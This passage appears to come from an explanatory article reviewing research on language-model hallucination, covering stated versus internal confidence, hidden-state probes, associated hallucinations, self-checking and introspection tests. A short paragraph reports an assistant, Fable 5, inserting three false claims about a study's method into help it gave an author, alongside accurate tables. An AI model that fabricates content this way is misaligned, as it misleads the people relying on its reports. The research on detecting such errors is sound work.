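The gap in the document test may be smaller than it looks, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Over all six models, 72% of wrong answers in the whole-folder condition had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but this share fell to about half under a provisional regrading. Confident errors remained common under every grading tried. The audit also used few questions, and its only author works at a company.

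While preparing the paper, Sánchez used Fable 5 as an assistant, and it gave him accurate tables of results and three false claims about how the study worked. He noticed no difference in tone between the two. When he challenged it, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This admission may show little insight, since he had already checked the documents and models trained on human ratings tend to agree with the user.

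Researchers can also ask a model for its confidence before it tries to answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, then had it attempt the other 87. Its forecasts for these averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%). Forecasting 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than the model's 0.351 (lower is better).

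The model's forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could use the forecasts to decide where to start. But the AUROC estimate is very uncertain because the model solved only nine problems. By a rough calculation, the true value could be anywhere from just above 0.5 to about 0.9.

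The way the model chose its problems probably widened the gap between forecast and result. If its estimates were too high for some conjectures and too low for others, a list of those it rated above 50% would contain a disproportionate share of the overestimates. Attempts on open conjectures also very rarely succeed, so even a fairly informative sign that a problem is solvable will often be wrong. And because the forecasts concern whether the model would find a proof, they don't show how sure it would have been of a false proof once it had written one.

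### Why stated and measured confidence diverge

A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from the probability it gave the same answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models choose answers on eight tasks with fixed options and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the average correlation between this rating and the probability the model had given its chosen option was 0.135, so each measure explained less than 2% of the variance in the other.

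One reason is that stated confidence is itself text. When a model writes "98%", it picks those tokens as it picks any others, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number matches the probability of the answer before it. The wording of the prompt can therefore change the number independently of that probability. Zhang and colleagues found that adding remarks such as approval or criticism could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to measured confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are also significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

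Another reason is that many models use only a small part of the scale. Smaller models often rated nearly every answer 8 or 10, so their ratings did almost nothing to distinguish one answer from another. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models without extended reasoning gave rounded figures 91% of the time when predicting ages at death. Answer probabilities can bunch together too. In models trained to follow instructions, they were often close to 1, and ratings of 9 or 10 were too coarse to reflect the small differences between them. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, which passes on some of the information it receives and discards the rest.

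Training can also change the two signals by different amounts. Stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points in the pretrained models and 29 points in the models trained to follow instructions. If raters reward confident wording, this training may raise a model's stated confidence without improving its answers. An officer's praise had a similar effect on Jennifer Thompson, raising her confidence without improving her memory.

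When a model's stated confidence doesn't match its answer probabilities, the mismatch doesn't show which is the better guide. Answer probabilities are often badly calibrated, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated in models trained to follow instructions. Even when the two match, both may be wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, models had to pick a humorous alteration of a name. Their accuracy was relatively low, but their stated confidence followed their answer probabilities unusually closely. The researchers suggest that both may have depended on how familiar the wording looked. If so, the stated confidence was not separate evidence for the answer.

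## What a language model's hidden states reveal about fabrication

Researchers with full access to a model can examine its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. These might separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence or its answer probabilities do.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. It computes each list from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and computes 5,376 numbers per token at each one. Only the last layer's numbers directly determine the probabilities for the next token, so earlier layers may contain information that never affects the answer.

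A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from hidden states. To build one that predicts errors, researchers have a model answer many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and record the hidden state h at a chosen token and layer. The simplest kind of probe then computes:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list with one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b until the probabilities fit the marks as well as possible. The researchers then test the probe on new answers.

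A successful probe shows that the hidden states behind right and wrong answers differ, but not that the difference represents truth or that the model uses it. The same doubts applied to the program that used patients' neurons to distinguish seen objects from imagined ones, since it may only have detected that the patients' eyes were shut.

Early results encouraged the view that models know whether what they say is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models estimate the probability that their own answers were true, and trained them to predict from a question alone whether they would get it right. Both methods worked fairly well, though the predictions from the question alone were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained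 a classifier on the hidden states of models reading true and false sentences. It sorted the sentences with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Later researchers have mostly accepted that there is a signal but disagreed about what it tracks.

Probes still do well on ordinary tests. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used attention, the process by which a model decides how much weight to give each earlier token. He measured how far the weights were from an even spread:

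D = log T − H

T is the number of tokens and H is the entropy of the weights, so D is 0 when the model weights every token equally. On four sets of questions and three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), probes using this measure had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.945. Van Dijk cautions that concentrated attention reflects confidence, not necessarily correctness. He also trained and tested each probe on questions from the same set, and scored every wrong answer alike, whatever its cause.

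### Familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described one way a model can come to fabricate an answer. They found patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default when a user asks a question and make the model more likely to reply that it can't answer. Other patterns become active when the question contains a familiar name. These suppress the default patterns, so the model may answer even when it lacks the information.

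The model correctly named the sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it replied that it didn't know. When the researchers activated the familiar-name patterns during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

The suppression can also happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model recognised his name and named a famous paper he had not written. Recognising a name is decent evidence that a model has learned something about the person, but it may not have learned the fact in question. People with persistent déjà vu have a similar false signal of familiarity, though they usually realise it is wrong. The researchers' method captures only part of what the model computes, so other causes may contribute to such errors.

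### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

When a model gives a wrong answer about a familiar subject, its hidden states might look just as they do when it knows the answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by sorting errors according to how much they depended on the subject of the question. They turned facts from Wikidata, an open database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as a person's name followed by "was born in the city of". Two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed them.

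For each wrong completion, the researchers ran the model again while blocking attention to the words that named the subject. They measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The average change for correct answers served as the threshold. They called errors with a larger change associated hallucinations, because the model relied heavily on the subject, and errors with a smaller change unassociated hallucinations. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's counts were similar.

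Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but he lived and worked in Chicago for years, and many texts mention him and the city together. The model has used a real association in the wrong sentence, which resembles what Robins calls misremembering. If the model writes that an obscure person was born in Portland, it may have relied only on the fact that such sentences end with a city.

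Hidden states in LLaMA were consistent with this. For both correct answers and associated hallucinations, a strong signal about the subject reached the token just before the answer. By layer 25, the hidden states at that token differed widely between questions, with an average similarity of about 0.2 (1 would mean that they all pointed in the same direction). The average similarity was about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, presumably because the hidden states reflected little besides the form of the sentence.

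Cheang and colleagues then tested how well five signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
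| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For LLaMA, every signal detected unassociated hallucinations well, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.93, but did much worse on associated ones, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.69. On these, answer probability and popularity (measured by views of the subject's Wikipedia page) were no better than guessing, and the three probes were only weakly predictive, scoring between 0.58 and 0.69. The probes therefore mostly detected whether the model was recalling something about the subject. That is useful because recalled answers are more often right. If a detector removed every unassociated hallucination and nothing else, the share of LLaMA's answers that were correct would rise from 29% to 71%. The remaining errors would be the 1,406 associated hallucinations, which these signals distinguish poorly from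 correct answers.

Associated hallucinations, the kind that is hard to detect, would also be concentrated in the subjects people ask about most. Of LLaMA's answers about the least popular subjects, 94% were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated hallucinations.

The researchers also trained LLaMA to decline questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations while keeping its correct answers. It then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly, almost the same rate as for associated hallucinations. When the researchers trained it on associated hallucinations instead, its refusal rate for them rose to only 33%.

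Part of this evidence is circular. Cheang and colleagues defined associated hallucinations as errors that depend on attention to the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so attention should look similar in both, as the researchers acknowledge. The definition also divides a continuous range at a threshold, and an error just below it may be much like one just above it. Better evidence comes from measurements the researchers did not use to label the errors. When they disrupted the hidden states of the subject or of the last token, the effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations were again similar. Even these measurements are not fully independent of the labels, since attention carries information from the subject to the last token.

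Confident errors also limit the usefulness of answer probabilities alone. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to write "I'm not sure" when the probability of their original answer had been low. This training required no record of which answers were right, but they found no detectable difference between its results and those of training with such a record. Llama-3.1-8B then answered only 38% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 45% to 16%. Wrong answers therefore made up only about 6% of all questions. Asaria and colleagues also report that 36% of all items were wrong answers given too confidently for the signal to flag, a figure that must assume a much laxer threshold. A stricter threshold removes more of the confident errors but leaves most questions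 unanswered.

### Right answers that a model does not give

A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the right one. Simhi and colleagues found that a change of wording could make a model miss questions it usually answered correctly. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for right answers in the middle layers of models that had just given wrong ones.

The researchers trained a probe to pick the first token of the right answer from a list that also contained up to eight wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities. In eight open models, it succeeded in 27% to 31% of the cases where the model had failed. The same probe trained on random labels succeeded in 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine options. When the researchers added two other ways of decoding the hidden states, only 10% to 16% of failures had a right answer that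 all three methods could find, so whether a model counts as having the answer depends partly on the decoding method.

Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final hidden state so that it supported the right answer's first token as strongly as it did in typical successes. The right token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after a random edit of the same size. But when the models continued writing, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were right. The same edit recovered the first token less often in five other models, in as few as 47% of failures. The edit also requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to correct errors.

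A comparison of prompts gives better evidence that some of these models had learned the facts. For a small number of questions, one prompt format produced the right answer and another did not. Copying the hidden state from the successful version into the later layers of the unsuccessful one produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases. A hidden state from a different question did so in at most 12%. (These are corrected figures. An error in an earlier version of the paper had distorted several results and one conclusion.)

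Based on these findings, a model can hold the information for a grounded answer while it writes a fabricated one. But the answers the researchers could decode were no easier to recover. Among failures with similar gaps between the right token and the chosen one, the edit worked less often in all eight models when the researchers could decode the right answer.

### A confidence signal stored after the answer

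If a model sometimes still encodes the right answer after giving a wrong one, checking the answer might reveal the mistake, depending on where the model's confidence comes from. In what neuroscientists call a first-order system, confidence comes from the same signal that selected the answer. When a model always writes its most probable token, that signal always favours the answer it has just given, so it can't indicate that another answer was better. A second-order system evaluates the finished answer separately, so it can indicate that the answer is wrong.

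Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence of a second-order signal, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They examined hidden states at the line break just after the answer. Hidden states there can depend on the question and the answer but not on later text, including a request for a confidence rating, yet they predicted the rating the model would give. In one analysis, the hidden states explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%.

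The researchers also showed that the model uses this signal. They replaced the hidden state after a high-confidence answer with the one after a low-confidence answer. The model's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had much less effect. In a separate test with a shorter prompt, blocking the model's access to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, while blocking access to the token after it changed about 10%. The line break is therefore one source of the stated rating, but probably not the only one.

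A signal can influence a rating without revealing errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. When it was then shown each answer and asked whether it was correct, Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

These figures imply that roughly 84% of the answers Gemma rejected were wrong, so a rejection was a good warning. Acceptance was less informative, raising the chance that an answer was right only from 75.5% to about 82%. Gemma was better at spotting wrong answers the researchers supplied than its own, especially when the supplied answers were implausible. This makes sense, because its own mistakes were the answers it had rated most likely.

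A probe on the hidden state after the answer predicted whether Gemma would accept that answer. Its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of other measures, which included stated confidence and answer probability. Among wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 and the combination 0.715. Answer probability alone was no better than chance at predicting which errors Gemma would catch (0.481).

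These high figures measure how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, which was often mistaken. For predicting whether an answer was correct, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and answer probability 0.76. The signal after the answer contains information about errors that these two measures lack, but it is mostly about which errors the model will detect.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the signal could predict successful corrections. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers on a second try, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe weakly predicted which ones were right, with an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence and the other outward measures could not. In the same test on Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.774.

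Cheang and colleagues and Kumaran's team asked different questions. Cheang's team did not ask models to check their answers, and Kumaran's did not sort errors by cause. The errors that Gemma accepted could be mostly associated hallucinations, which would make the two sets of results consistent, but neither team tested this.

### Correctness or the model's own verdict

Gemma's verdicts suggest another explanation for the success of probes. Most of a model's right answers are ones it would accept, and wrong answers are more often ones it would reject. A probe trained to recognise right answers might therefore learn to recognise accepted ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two possibilities by dividing answers into four groups:

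| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

A probe that tracked correctness would score correct answers that the model judged incorrect above incorrect answers that it judged correct, and a probe that tracked the model's verdict would do the opposite. An ordinary test can't distinguish these probes if the model judged most of the answers accurately.

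Lu recorded hidden states at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it. If the letters stand for the average hidden state in each group, two directions separate the influences of verdict and correctness:

verdict direction = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

correctness direction = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The first direction compares accepted answers with rejected ones, giving right and wrong answers equal weight. The second compares right answers with wrong ones, giving accepted and rejected answers equal weight. In four open models with up to 14 billion parameters, Lu calculated both directions from maths problems and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse.

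On the answers in B and C, the verdict direction predicted the model's verdict in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44. Lu also built a direction from the correctness labels alone, as an ordinary probe does, and it too predicted the model's verdict in every test.

Jill had a similar problem when her belief that Jack was angry made his face look angry. Someone who uses such a probe to check a model may think the result is independent evidence when it mostly reflects the model's own assessment. The result is still useful, as Gemma's rejections were, but it shouldn't count as further evidence for that assessment.

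Lu tested only hard questions, which a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong over eight attempts, and kept them only when the model's verdicts were confident. The results therefore don't show how often correctness and verdict conflict in ordinary use. Lu also tested simple averages, and a more complex probe or one trained for a particular subject might find a better signal of correctness. But the results do show that a probe that works on a new subject isn't necessarily detecting truth, because a verdict can also carry over from maths to films.

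### New subjects and other languages

Some error signals don't carry over from one language to another at all. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on six open models answering questions in English or Arabic, then tested them in the other language. The detectors combined measurements of hidden states, attention and token probabilities. The questions in both languages came from TruthfulQA, a set based on common misconceptions, so only the language changed.

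Detectors tested in a language they weren't trained on had AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.78. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English did as well on Arabic answers as one trained in Arabic (both about 0.78). For Silma, a model built mainly for Arabic, training the detector in English instead of Arabic lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.43. An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than no signal, because someone who trusted the detector would tend to keep wrong answers and discard right ones.

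Changing the set of questions had mixed effects. Detectors trained on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.86 on HalluScore, another set of Arabic questions. For four of the six models, they did better there than detectors trained on HalluScore. Detectors trained on HalluScore had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.74 on the Arabic TruthfulQA. Alansari and colleagues suggest that the answers to HalluScore's harder, more ambiguous questions gave the detectors less to learn from.

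The test sets contained only about 200 questions each, and another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. The researchers rescaled the measurements separately in each language. To do the same, a user would need a batch of answers in the new language but wouldn't need to know which were right. With those reservations, a probe's score on the questions it was trained on appears to be a poor guide to its score elsewhere.

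All the 2025 and 2026 probe studies described here used open models, because companies rarely give outsiders access to the hidden states of their commercial models. Most of the models studied had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest, Gemma, had 27 billion. The division between associated and unassociated hallucinations comes from tests of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may confuse association with knowledge less often, or they may do so more often because they learn more associations.

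### Whether a model can tell which words were its own

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested a machine version of reality monitoring by checking whether Anthropic's Claude models can distinguish words they meant to write from words that someone else put in their answers.

In one example, the experimenter asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, and inserted "bread" as its answer. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. This response alone proves little, since anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" was an odd answer.

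Lindsey then took the pattern of activity that represents bread and added it to the model's hidden states from before the answer. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the model now more often said that it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect. The model's reply must therefore have depended on its earlier hidden states as well as on the text.

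However, the model had not produced the word in either condition. It accepted "bread" because the word matched earlier activity, which the experimenter had also inserted. Many people accepted a swapped photograph as their choice and explained why they had preferred it, although nobody had tampered with their memory of choosing. Comparing a word with earlier activity can catch a word inserted on its own, but it fails if someone has also altered the earlier activity to match.

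The ability was also unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Lu cites later work by Singh and colleagues, who found that surface cues can reproduce some apparent successes at introspection. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether reading a stored confidence signal counts as introspection in any strong sense.

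A model that passed Lindsey's test every time could still hallucinate without noticing. The test checks whether a model can tell if it produced a word, and a model that makes up a birthday does produce the date. To recognise the date as fabricated, the model would have to tell whether it had learned or guessed it.
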